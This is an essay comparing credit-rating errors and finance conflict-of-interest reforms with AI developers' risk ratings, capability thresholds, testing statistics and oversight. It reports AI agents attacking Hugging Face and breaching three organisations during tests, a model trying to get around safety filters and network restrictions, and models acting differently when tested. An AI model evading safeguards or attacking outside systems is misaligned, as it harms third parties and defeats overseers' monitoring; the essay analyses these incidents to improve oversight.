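*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the method with two bonds. Each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it pays only if both bonds pay. The senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, like two coin tosses, the senior claim fails 1% of the time (10% of 10%). With three bonds and three claims, the safest claim fails 0.1% of the time.

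The senior claim the bank has created is far safer than any bond in the pool, but only because the bonds rarely default together. If they always defaulted together, the senior claim would fail 10% of the time, as often as a single bond.

Real pools contain many more loans. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default this year, and the top slice loses money only if 15 or more default. If the defaults are independent, the top slice loses money in about 0.014% of years, or once in 7,400 years.

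Now suppose that all the borrowers depend on house prices. In nine years out of ten, prices hold up and 3.33% of the loans default. In the tenth year, prices fall and 20% default, with a 92% chance that 15 or more loans will default. The top slice therefore loses money in about 9.2% of years, or one in 11. That is nearly 700 times as often as before, although the average default rate is still 5%.

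A larger pool doesn't solve this problem. With 1,000 loans and a limit of 150 defaults, independent defaults would practically never reach the limit, but defaults in a bad year still would. Historical data may not reveal the problem. If each year has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, there is a 35% chance of going ten years without a bad one. An honest analyst with only those ten years of data would see a default rate of 3.33% and no sign that the loans tend to fail together.

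The rating agencies believed that if one mortgage security went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*. They expected successful loans in one region to offset losses in another. Instead, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

Some bankers had earlier pooled more varied assets, including mobile home loans, aircraft leases and mutual fund fees. When several of these did badly, many in the industry concluded that no manager could be an expert in so many fields. They turned to mortgages, which had a good record. This made it more likely that everything in a pool would fail for the same reason.

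### How small errors became large ones

Investors were reluctant to buy the lower slices of mortgage securities, so bankers pooled these slices into new securities called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. They then cut each CDO into slices, most of which the agencies rated AAA.

Coval and colleagues simulated what happens when the agencies' assumptions are slightly wrong. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and assumed that investors would recover half the value of any bond that defaulted. They set the correlation between defaults in the same pool at 0.2, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (all or none default). In each pool, the middle slice absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value, and the top slice absorbed anything beyond that. They then combined the 40 middle slices into a second pool and sliced it the same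 way.

The table shows how the grades changed when they altered one assumption at a time. It leaves out plus and minus signs.

| Slice | Original grade | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% | Default rate 12.5% | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool, top | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A |
| First pool, middle | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB |
| Second pool, top | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA |
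| Second pool, middle | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale | B |

At a default rate of 10%, the first pool's top slice lost its AAA grade, but its expected payment fell by only 0.01%. The second pool's middle slice, which also began as AAA, lost half its expected payment. This was because each slice that the second pool held became worthless once losses in the pool it came from reached 12%, so a modest rise in defaults could make many of them worthless. The second pool's top slice kept its AAA grade at a default rate of 10% but fell to B at 12.5%, so an investor who relied on the grade would have had very little warning.

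The real securities behaved similarly. Fitch's model for rating CDOs used its historical figures for corporate bonds, which put the chance of default within ten years at 0.19% for a AAA bond and 3.74% for a BBB bond. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the AAA slices it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Of 30 AAA slices in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell below investment grade.

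An index of 20 BBB mortgage securities from the first half of 2007 had an average grade of CCC by August 2008 and traded at about five cents on the dollar. On Fitch's scale, a CCC bond has a 49% chance of defaulting within ten years. The original grades could have been roughly right only if the agencies and the market were both extremely wrong a year later. Downgrades and falling prices are not defaults, however, and frightened investors may sell too cheaply.

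### Did the ratings at least put securities in the right order?

The agencies stress that their ratings rank securities by risk and do not promise a particular default rate. The record partly supports this defence, because AAA slices did better than the rest even though their grades were much too high. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of all the slices it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans, compared with 14% of those first rated AAA.

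Ratings could hardly have misordered the slices within a single pool, because the contract makes the lower slices take losses first. Comparisons between different kinds of security were less reliable. In the simulation, two slices with the same AAA grade performed very differently when the default rate doubled. An investor who chose a AAA mortgage CDO over an ordinary BBB corporate bond for its higher grade could easily have bought the riskier security.

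Knowing which risks are greater is enough for some decisions, but others require knowing how large the risks are. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too high will still show which of two rooms is colder, but not whether the pipes are about to freeze. International rules required banks to hold only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. That rule depended on the level of risk, which the agencies had got wrong.

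Like credit raters, AI developers can often rank risks better than they can estimate their absolute level. They can give two models the same tests and see which is more capable or misbehaves more often. But judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, or how likely a catastrophe is, requires estimating an absolute level.

### Was it the conflict of interest or an honest mistake?

Senator Levin, who chaired the Senate inquiry, blamed the conflict of interest. In his opening statement, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he said the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis and that "they did it for the money". The inquiry's report cited internal emails as evidence that agency staff knew their ratings would not "hold" and delayed tougher criteria, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Goldman, Ratings Agencies and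 Others Blasted in Senate Report for "Crappy" MBS*.

Coval and colleagues quote other emails, which the SEC found at one agency. An analyst worried that the firm's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk. A manager hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Investigators pick out the most damaging emails, so these show that some staff knew of the danger, but they don't show how many did.

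Other evidence suggests that many people sincerely believed in the ratings. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the insurer AIG kept or guaranteed slices they considered almost riskless, and suffered some of the largest losses. In *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010), Weill, who worked for Moody's, told the crisis inquiry that in early 2007 the agency believed the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection, but he had an obvious reason to say so. The banks' losses are better evidence. However, bankers earned bonuses when a deal closed, so a bank could keep a slice that nobody had examined carefully.

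Fitch's error also looks more like a sincere mistake than a deception, because the firm told investors about its model's weakness on a call in March 2007. When a fund manager's colleague asked what the model assumed about house prices, Fitch replied that it assumed they would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for 50 years. Fitch added that if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period, the model would "break down completely" and the damage might reach the AAA slices.

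The conflict can also influence an honest rater. Raghavan (2019), in *Rating Analyst Degrees of Freedom*, points out that an analyst building a model must choose how much data to collect and which statistical methods to use. Several options may be defensible for each choice. An analyst who expects the loans to be safe may stop adjusting the model once its results match that expectation.

Raghavan compares this with a problem in psychology. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn took random data with no real effects and made four kinds of choice that researchers commonly make, such as when to stop collecting data. They got a "significant" result in 61% of their simulated studies, although the standard test is supposed to give a false positive only 5% of the time. Raghavan argues that regulators, looking back, usually cannot distinguish such errors from bad faith, though he does not claim to have shown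 that rating analysts made their errors in this way.

The belief that mortgages in different regions were independent best explains the size of the rating error, because banks with their own money at risk believed it too. The agencies' conflict of interest better explains why they were slow to correct the error, and why securities from their largest clients later lost more value than those from small ones. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But honest agencies with the same models would still have rated many of these securities AAA, and an AI developer with no financial stake could make a similar mistake.

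### What does a clean test show?

Developers often support a claim of safety by reporting that a model never misbehaved in a test. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 300 trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Statisticians conventionally reject an assumption that makes the result this unlikely, so the test rules out failure rates above about 1%. It does not rule out a rate of 0.5%, at which a model would pass all 300 trials 22% of the time.

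Dividing three by the number of trials run without a failure gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. After 30 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean trials. So when OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target in a test, the value of that result depends heavily on the number of trials.

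The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 trials are 30 slight variations on each of ten situations, the model may respond the same way to every variation of a situation. The developer then has closer to ten independent trials, which can't rule out a failure rate of 25%. If the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, even a million trials may reveal little about how it behaves in real use.

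Some failures are too rare for a small test to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions when staff used it, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a test of 300 responses would find nothing 97% of the time, but a million responses would contain about 100 such attempts.

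Developers can reduce the danger by adding safeguards. Suppose a harmful action has to get past the model's training, a monitoring program and a barrier around the computer it runs on, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time, as with the three bonds. But one mistake could disable several of them. Someone setting up a hacking test might remove the model's usual restrictions and accidentally connect it to the internet. If every failure had a shared cause like this, three safeguards would be no better than one.

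Coval and colleagues recommend that raters allow for the possibility that their assumptions are wrong. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the 100 loans are independent, and gives a 10% chance to the version with occasional bad years. The chance that the top slice loses money is then 0.9 × 0.014% + 0.1 × 9.2%, or about 0.93%, which is nearly 70 times higher than if the analyst were certain the loans were independent.

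The same applies to a developer that calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and the true risk in that case is 1%, the overall chance of catastrophe is at least one in 10,000. When the estimated risk is very small, most of the overall risk may come from the possibility that the argument behind the estimate is wrong.

### From "very low" to "low"

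Anthropic has rated its models' misalignment risk, the danger that a model's own harmful actions will contribute to a catastrophe, since at least October 2025. That month, a trial report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low" on 24 July.

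The label stayed the same while Anthropic's own assessment of the risk rose. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic also considered Opus 5 riskier than models it had released before Mythos Preview. A reader who followed only the label would have missed these increases, just as an investor who followed only the AAA rating on the second pool's slice would have missed its growing danger. But Anthropic disclosed the comparisons, so its readers had more information than a credit grade gives.

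Similar risk labels are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because its summary had called the risk "low" and a later section "very low". This was probably a drafting slip, but readers could not have told from the labels alone which was right.

On 14 August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had given Opus 5 the lower rating only three weeks before, though that rating covered a single model rather than Anthropic's models together. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. A sudden jump in the models' abilities is therefore unlikely to explain the change.

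The August report gives outsiders more to examine than an adjective such as "unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic set out its reasoning on misalignment formally, but finds the sections on automated research and on weapons less formal. With a formal model, a critic can change one assumption, such as how often monitoring fails, and see how much the conclusion depends on it.

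Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping people make known chemical or biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its assessment of the risk for that category, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A filter doesn't raise an alarm when it misses a dangerous request, so a lack of alarms could have looked like evidence of safety. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap, but it had been relying on a safeguard that was weaker than it thought.

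### How do developers decide that a threshold has not been reached?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

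As a precaution, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached the first threshold, though it admits this is hard to be sure of. It decided that Opus 5 had not reached the second.

The second decision rested on more than the test scores. Anthropic had set thresholds for notable performance, and Opus 5 exceeded the main ones on both automated tests relevant to new weapons. In one, it did better than three-quarters of 57 human specialists at predicting and designing genetic sequences. Anthropic regards such results as necessary for the dangerous ability but not sufficient. It did not run trials with human participants or bring in experts to probe the model, because it considered Opus 5 no more capable than Mythos 5.

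Part of the evidence for that comparison came from a small protein-design experiment. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, after getting stuck checking its own work.

Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would fail twice in a row 9% of the time. Mowshowitz also objects that a sensible user would not leave a model idle for eight hours in the middle of an expensive project, and that what matters is how much such a user could get out of the model. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale and that even experts struggle to get a model to do its best scientific work.

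The decision also depends on an earlier one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the second threshold and that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5, and concluded that Opus 5 was below the threshold too. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, this reasoning can't clear Opus 5 or any later model judged by the same comparison. Such judgements can all be wrong together, like mortgages that all depend on house prices. A developer could publish ten of them and still have only one independent piece of evidence about the level of danger.

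Anthropic gave two reasons for deciding that Opus 5 was below the threshold for automated AI research. It had not seen AI double the pace of its progress for a sustained period, and the model was not close to replacing its research staff. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which seems to weaken the first reason. However, METR's estimate had a wide range, and some of the acceleration may have come from sources other than AI.

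Anthropic's February judgement on automated research rested mainly on its survey of 16 staff. Even if all 16 had said that a model could not replace a researcher, up to 17% of the whole staff might have disagreed, assuming the 16 were a random sample. The larger sample that METR recommended would fix that problem, but colleagues who share information and assumptions can all make the same mistake.

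Staff opinions can still be valuable. At the rating agencies, some employees saw problems that the published ratings hid. Asking staff anonymously which assumption they trust least might reveal more than asking them whether a model has crossed a line.

Tests are also becoming less useful for this decision. Models now score so highly on Anthropic's best research tasks that the tasks can no longer detect further improvement, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction. Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a separate test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. If Anthropic is less sure of its rating, it should give more weight to the possibility that the risk is higher.

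OpenAI took a more cautious approach to GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its safety policy, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level.

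If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have gone more than three weeks without the stricter controls. The decision goes against the expectation that developers will say "not reached" to avoid the cost of safeguards. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, so it would have struggled to defend a reassuring judgement. A Critical rating is also a sign to buyers of security tools that the model is powerful.

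### The breaches of 2026 as tests of earlier claims

A developer that runs a hacking test assumes that the test will not affect anyone outside. That assumption proved wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents that were supposed to be isolated attacked Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which OpenAI's incident report dated to 11–13 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

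The number of agents involved shows why correlation matters. If each agent had a 5% chance of joining, independent of the others, about 60 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. But the agents faced similar circumstances and could exchange messages, so they could fail together. Testing one agent alone many times would not have measured that risk.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Six days earlier, Anthropic had reported in Opus 5's system card that its monitoring of that model's internal use had found no malicious actions.

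The two statements are compatible, because the earlier one concerned a different model and only the activity that Anthropic had monitored. The earlier statement could still have reassured readers too much. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later said that the company had expanded monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its advanced AI agents, so the earlier monitoring must have missed some of that use. It also said that the company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it added monitoring to them.

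Like the banks that kept their own AAA slices, both companies probably believed that their precautions would work. They had a lot to lose from attacking outsiders and nothing obvious to gain. But money can influence even people who are sincere. A developer in a hurry may spend less time checking a barrier it already believes is secure.

### How much can a few incidents show?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Measuring this requires many numerical forecasts. A handful of incidents can't show whether a developer is well calibrated in general, but one incident can count heavily against a specific claim. Suppose a developer had put the chance of a breach like those of 2026 at 1% a year, and a critic had put it at 50%. A breach in the first year would be 50 times as likely under the critic's estimate as under the developer's.

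"Very low" was a claim about catastrophe, however, and none of the breaches was a catastrophe. They still matter because they test an assumption behind that claim, which is how often breaches happen. Suppose a developer expects one breach every ten years and thinks that one breach in 1,000 would lead to catastrophe. The yearly chance of catastrophe is then one in 10,000. If breaches actually happen four times a year and each is just as unlikely to lead to catastrophe, the chance is one in 250, which is 40 times higher, though some people would still call it "very low".

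The public also doesn't know how many tests the developers ran without a breach, or how many breaches nobody noticed. Three breaches caused by the same kind of mistake are closer to one piece of evidence than three. A developer that searches its records carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so the company that discloses the most incidents may not be the most dangerous.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of safety. If the true chance were 5% a year, ten years would pass without one 60% of the time. Developers could build a track record sooner by predicting how many smaller failures they will have each year, such as agents exceeding their permissions, and then publishing the actual count. But a developer that predicts small failures accurately might not be able to do the same for catastrophes. Rating agencies' long experience with corporate bonds did little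 to prepare them for pools of mortgages that could all default together.

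## Which reforms reduced bias in finance, and what did they cost?

An AI developer would need years to build a record of accurate predictions about its own failures. Financial regulators tried to reduce bias in stock research and credit ratings without waiting for better forecasters. They separated analysts from the bankers who profited from optimistic research, required advisers to disclose conflicts of interest, and exposed rating agencies to lawsuits. Economists and psychologists have tested all three remedies, and the results suggest what each might achieve at an AI developer.

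### Separating analysts from bankers

In April 2003, ten Wall Street firms settled charges over research that had favoured their investment-banking clients. Two more firms settled in 2004 on much the same terms. A fact sheet from the SEC sets out the main rules of this agreement, known as the Global Settlement:

- Research and investment banking had to have separate offices, budgets, reporting lines and legal staff.
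- Bankers could not evaluate analysts, influence their pay or choose which companies they covered.
- Analysts' pay had to depend in significant part on the quality and accuracy of their research.
- Analysts could not help to win banking business.
- Each firm had to hire an independent monitor to check that it was following the rules.

The ten original firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion without admitting or denying the charges. That total included $432.5 million to supply their customers with research from independent firms. Two well-known analysts, Jack Grubman ($15 million) and Henry Blodget ($4 million), also agreed to pay and to leave the industry for good.

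Analysts' recommendations became much less one-sided. *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that analysts had at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell. By June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. The reforms can't account for the whole change, because the share of buy recommendations began to fall in mid-2000, as internet shares were collapsing. The first new rules came almost two years later.

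A better test compares affiliated analysts with other analysts in the same period. In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) compared recommendations from before September 2002 with those from then until the end of 2004. In the earlier period, affiliated analysts, whose employers had recently underwritten a company's shares, were more likely than others to recommend buying them. In the later period they were no more likely to do so, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations. An earlier version of the study with the same title, by Wang and Kadan, found that after the reforms analysts in general were still reluctant to be pessimistic about companies that had sold new shares, and that affiliated analysts were more reluctant than others.

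Only 12 brokers were subject to the Settlement, but all brokers had to follow new industry rules, which were less strict in some respects. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, used this difference to find out whether the Settlement or the rules had worked. They measured how far each recommendation was from the median for the same stock between 1998 and 2009, and counted an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's bank had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger.

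After the Settlement, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks but remained strong at the others. In a summary of the study, Larocque (2017) adds that the remaining bias at the 12 banks seemed to come from analysts hired before the Settlement. Analysts hired later showed none, and by 2009 the bias there had disappeared. At the other banks, both groups favoured clients.

Corwin and his co-authors conclude that the Settlement gave the banks it punished more to lose from publishing biased research, while the industry-wide rules largely failed to reduce bias at other large banks. The study shows that binding rules against the conflict of interest were not enough by themselves. It can't show how much of the improvement at the 12 punished banks came from separation, because those banks faced stricter rules and had also just been through a humiliating investigation.

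### How analysts adapted

The Settlement also required each bank to set up a committee to review important changes in its analysts' price targets. Some banks defined "important" as a change of 10% or more. *Banks' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production* (Piorkowski, 2022) found that analysts at these banks made fewer changes above 10% and more below it. An analyst who wanted to raise a target from $100 to $112 could avoid the committee by raising it to $109 and then, weeks later, to $112.

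Analysts published changes later when the committee had to review them, yet Piorkowski found little evidence that reviewed targets were less optimistic than others. Only UBS had publicly disclosed a 10% limit. He inferred that Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers had one from a sudden drop in the number of their target changes at 10%. He also could not rule out that banks without a fixed limit reviewed their analysts in other ways. Still, it is plausible that analysts avoided review. One former senior analyst told Piorkowski that he had sometimes reconsidered a change because the committee would slow him down.

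AI developers face a similar problem if they require a full assessment only when a new model is much more capable than the last one. Staff under pressure could release several small improvements, none of which triggers a full assessment. A developer could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one it fully assessed. It could also fully assess a few of the smaller releases at random, so that staff could never be sure of avoiding one.

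Removing one conflict may also make another more important. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who covered banks and might therefore want to work for the companies they judged. The analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a bank that could be a future employer, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which gave the bank an easy target to beat. This pattern became stronger after the Settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

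An outside evaluator who hopes to join an AI developer is in the same position, and few other employers want the same specialist skills. A ban on fees would not remove this conflict. Evaluators could agree to wait a year or two before working for a company they have assessed, though this would make it harder to recruit evaluators.

### What separation cost

Investment banking revenue had paid for much of the banks' research. Once banks could no longer use it to pay analysts, top analysts' annual pay fell to about a quarter of its 2000 peak by 2008, according to a Cato Institute article. Pay would probably have fallen anyway, because a stock market bubble peaked in 2000 and 2008 was a year of financial crisis.

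The Rotman School of Management reports that the departure rate of star analysts at investment banks rose from 5.1% before the reforms to 11.8% afterwards, while the rate at other firms didn't change. Some left the profession, and others went to work for investors, who keep their analysts' research to themselves. *Regulations and Brain Drain*, the source of these figures, found that the departing stars' recommendations and forecast revisions had been more informative than those of the analysts who kept covering the same companies.

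Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative overall. Investors learned more from buy recommendations than before, because analysts issued them less freely, but less from holds and sells. A hold is a strong hint of trouble when analysts rate nearly every share a buy, but it is much less informative once they issue holds routinely.

Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a later study in which analysts gave better recommendations to institutional investors after the Settlement, but not to small investors, who had been most likely to take a "buy" literally.

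The banks eventually persuaded regulators that the rules cost too much. They particularly disliked the requirement that compliance staff supervise conversations between analysts and bankers. In December 2025, the SEC announced that it had agreed to end the remaining restrictions (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court has since approved the change. One SEC commissioner called the requirements "outdated and costly", according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025).

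*Time to Move On*, by Robert Cook, makes the case for this decision. Cook runs FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, whose own rule now covers the former Settlement banks and more than 250 other firms. He points out that this rule still stops bankers from influencing analysts' pay or reading their draft research. He adds that the Settlement had not prevented misconduct, since analysts at several Settlement banks broke the rules in 2014 while competing for a share offering.

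Cook is defending his own organisation's rule, and a few violations don't contradict the large average improvement that Corwin and his co-authors measured. Their study suggests that industry-wide rules are weaker, but it covers only the years up to 2009, and FINRA adopted a stronger rule in 2015, so nobody can yet say whether the bias will return. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the lead underwriters of Anthropic's share offering, were Settlement banks. Their analysts can now cover Anthropic without the Settlement's extra restrictions.

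### Separation inside an AI developer

In much the same way, the people who assess a model's dangers can be separated from those who sell it. The table lists the nearest equivalents to the finance reforms.

| Rule for banks | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Bankers do not evaluate analysts or influence their pay | Product managers do not evaluate risk assessors, whose bonuses do not depend on launches |
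| Bankers do not choose which companies analysts cover | Product teams do not choose which dangers assessors test for |
| Research has its own budget and reporting line | Assessors report to a board committee, which also sets their budget |
| Analysts do not help to win banking clients | Assessors do not help to market the model |

Separating assessors completely from engineers would make the assessments worse. Assessors need to know how the engineers trained a model and what went wrong during training, and will learn most of this by talking to them. The Settlement likewise allowed communication that helped analysts judge a proposed deal for the bank. A developer should separate assessors' pay and careers from those of the product teams, but let the two groups share information freely.

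Pay is the hardest part to separate. Observers told GAO that even after the Settlement, an analyst's pay could depend on the bank's overall profits, including those from investment banking. The problem is worse at AI developers, because they often pay staff partly in shares. If a risk assessor owns $2 million of the company's shares and a delayed launch would cut the price by 5%, an honest warning could cost the assessor $100,000. The developer could pay assessors in cash instead, but unless it paid them a lot, the best ones might leave, as the star analysts did.

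An internal audit function would check whether the developer's safeguards and procedures work. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who report to the board, so the managers they criticise do not control their work. They are standard at listed companies and banks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence in December 2025 that anyone was providing this kind of assurance about developers' wider organisation or their compliance with their own safety policies. Outside checks mostly covered specific model abilities and safeguards.

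Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. An audit of the model tests its dangerous abilities most directly, but goes out of date fastest and needs scarce specialists. An audit of the surrounding systems might check whether monitoring covers every use of an unreleased model. Such an audit is cheaper and could have caught the eleven-month gap that Anthropic found in its weapons filters. An audit of decision-making might check who can overrule a safety objection. Since developers had been releasing major models about every 110 days, an annual audit could miss two or three releases.

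Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access, whereas outside evaluators can see only what their contracts allow. A developer also has less reason to fear that its own employees will leak its secrets. But internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and the public may never read what they find. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. That would add expertise, but only an independent-minded board could protect an auditor who wanted to stop a profitable launch.

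The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, calls for something similar from developers. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Rating agencies had internal controls before 2008. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, notes that they assigned ratings by committee, used fixed fee schedules and kept ratings separate from their other services. In 2003, the SEC concluded that such policies had effectively addressed the conflict of interest. Five years later, its staff found that some agencies had let people involved in ratings join fee discussions, against the agencies' own policies.

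The Accord's external auditor might catch violations like these but could miss the bias that the rules are meant to prevent. GAO reports that by early 2006 the monitors had found all 12 Settlement banks generally in compliance. Corwin and his co-authors still found bias at those banks in the first years after the Settlement. Both findings can be true because the monitors mainly examined policies and procedures, while the researchers examined recommendations. An AI developer could likewise have a well-run safety committee that consistently underestimates danger. An auditor could check for this by comparing the committee's past judgements with later test results and incidents.

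The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives developers weaker incentives than the industry rules gave banks, and those rules failed to remove bias at the banks outside the Settlement. The Accord could still be useful if signatories publish what their auditors find, because customers and courts could then use the findings to hold them accountable.

### Telling people about the conflict

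Under the Settlement, banks had to warn on the first page of every research report that they did business with companies they covered and might have a conflict of interest. Such a warning costs almost nothing, and it seems obvious that people who know about a conflict will be harder to mislead.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggested value from an adviser who had seen the jar close up. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, but some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. The researchers told only some participants about this conflict.

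Advisers whose conflict was disclosed gave higher, more biased suggestions than those whose conflict stayed hidden. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. For example, suppose the coins being estimated are worth $20. With the conflict hidden, an adviser suggests $23 and the estimator subtracts $1, giving $22. With the conflict disclosed, the adviser suggests $27 and the estimator subtracts $4, giving $23, which is further from the true value despite the larger discount.

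Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons for the increased bias. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also find exaggeration more acceptable once disclosure has warned the listener.

Later work limits how widely this finding applies. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated the result of their experiment in its title, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them declined it when they had to disclose it, so that they would have nothing to disclose. Unlike the advisers in the original study, professional evaluators can refuse money that creates a conflict, and they have a reputation to protect with the people they advise.

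For AI evaluators, disclosure will therefore probably do the most good before they sign a contract. METR says publicly that it takes no payment for assessing risks, and an evaluator that had to print its fees on the first page of every report might decide to do the same. If an evaluator keeps the conflict, readers need to know how much the developer pays, whether the evaluator expects more work from it, and whether any staff own its shares or are seeking jobs there. A statement that the evaluator "may have commercial relationships" with the developer is too vague to help readers decide how much to discount its findings.

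Disclosing an evaluator's record would help readers more. The Settlement required each bank to publish a quarterly chart of every analyst's ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts, so that investors could compare them with what happened. An AI evaluator could publish a similar list of the dangers it had reported or ruled out, and note which judgements proved wrong. The list should include assessments that developers never released, even if only by date and subject, because omitting them would make lenient evaluators look better than they are.

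Everyone knows that a developer sells the model it is assessing, so disclosing this conflict of interest at the top of a system card would give readers no new information and could make the developer seem more candid than its evidence justifies.

### Making raters liable

For decades, rating agencies had special protection from lawsuits, and courts often treated ratings as opinions. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 weakened this protection by letting investors sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to reasonably investigate a security it rated. It also removed an exemption that shielded agencies from liability for ratings quoted in a company's registration statement.

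The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in these documents. SEC rules required sellers of securities backed by car loans and similar assets to include the ratings, so new public sales stalled. Within days, the SEC said it would not enforce that requirement, and later extended this relief indefinitely. The new liability threatened to shut down the market before anyone could tell whether it improved the ratings.

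*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the law. After it passed, the rating agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for bonds that did not default within a year. Their downgrades also became less informative to investors. The researchers found no evidence that ratings had become more accurate at predicting default, as they should have if the agencies had merely stopped inflating them.

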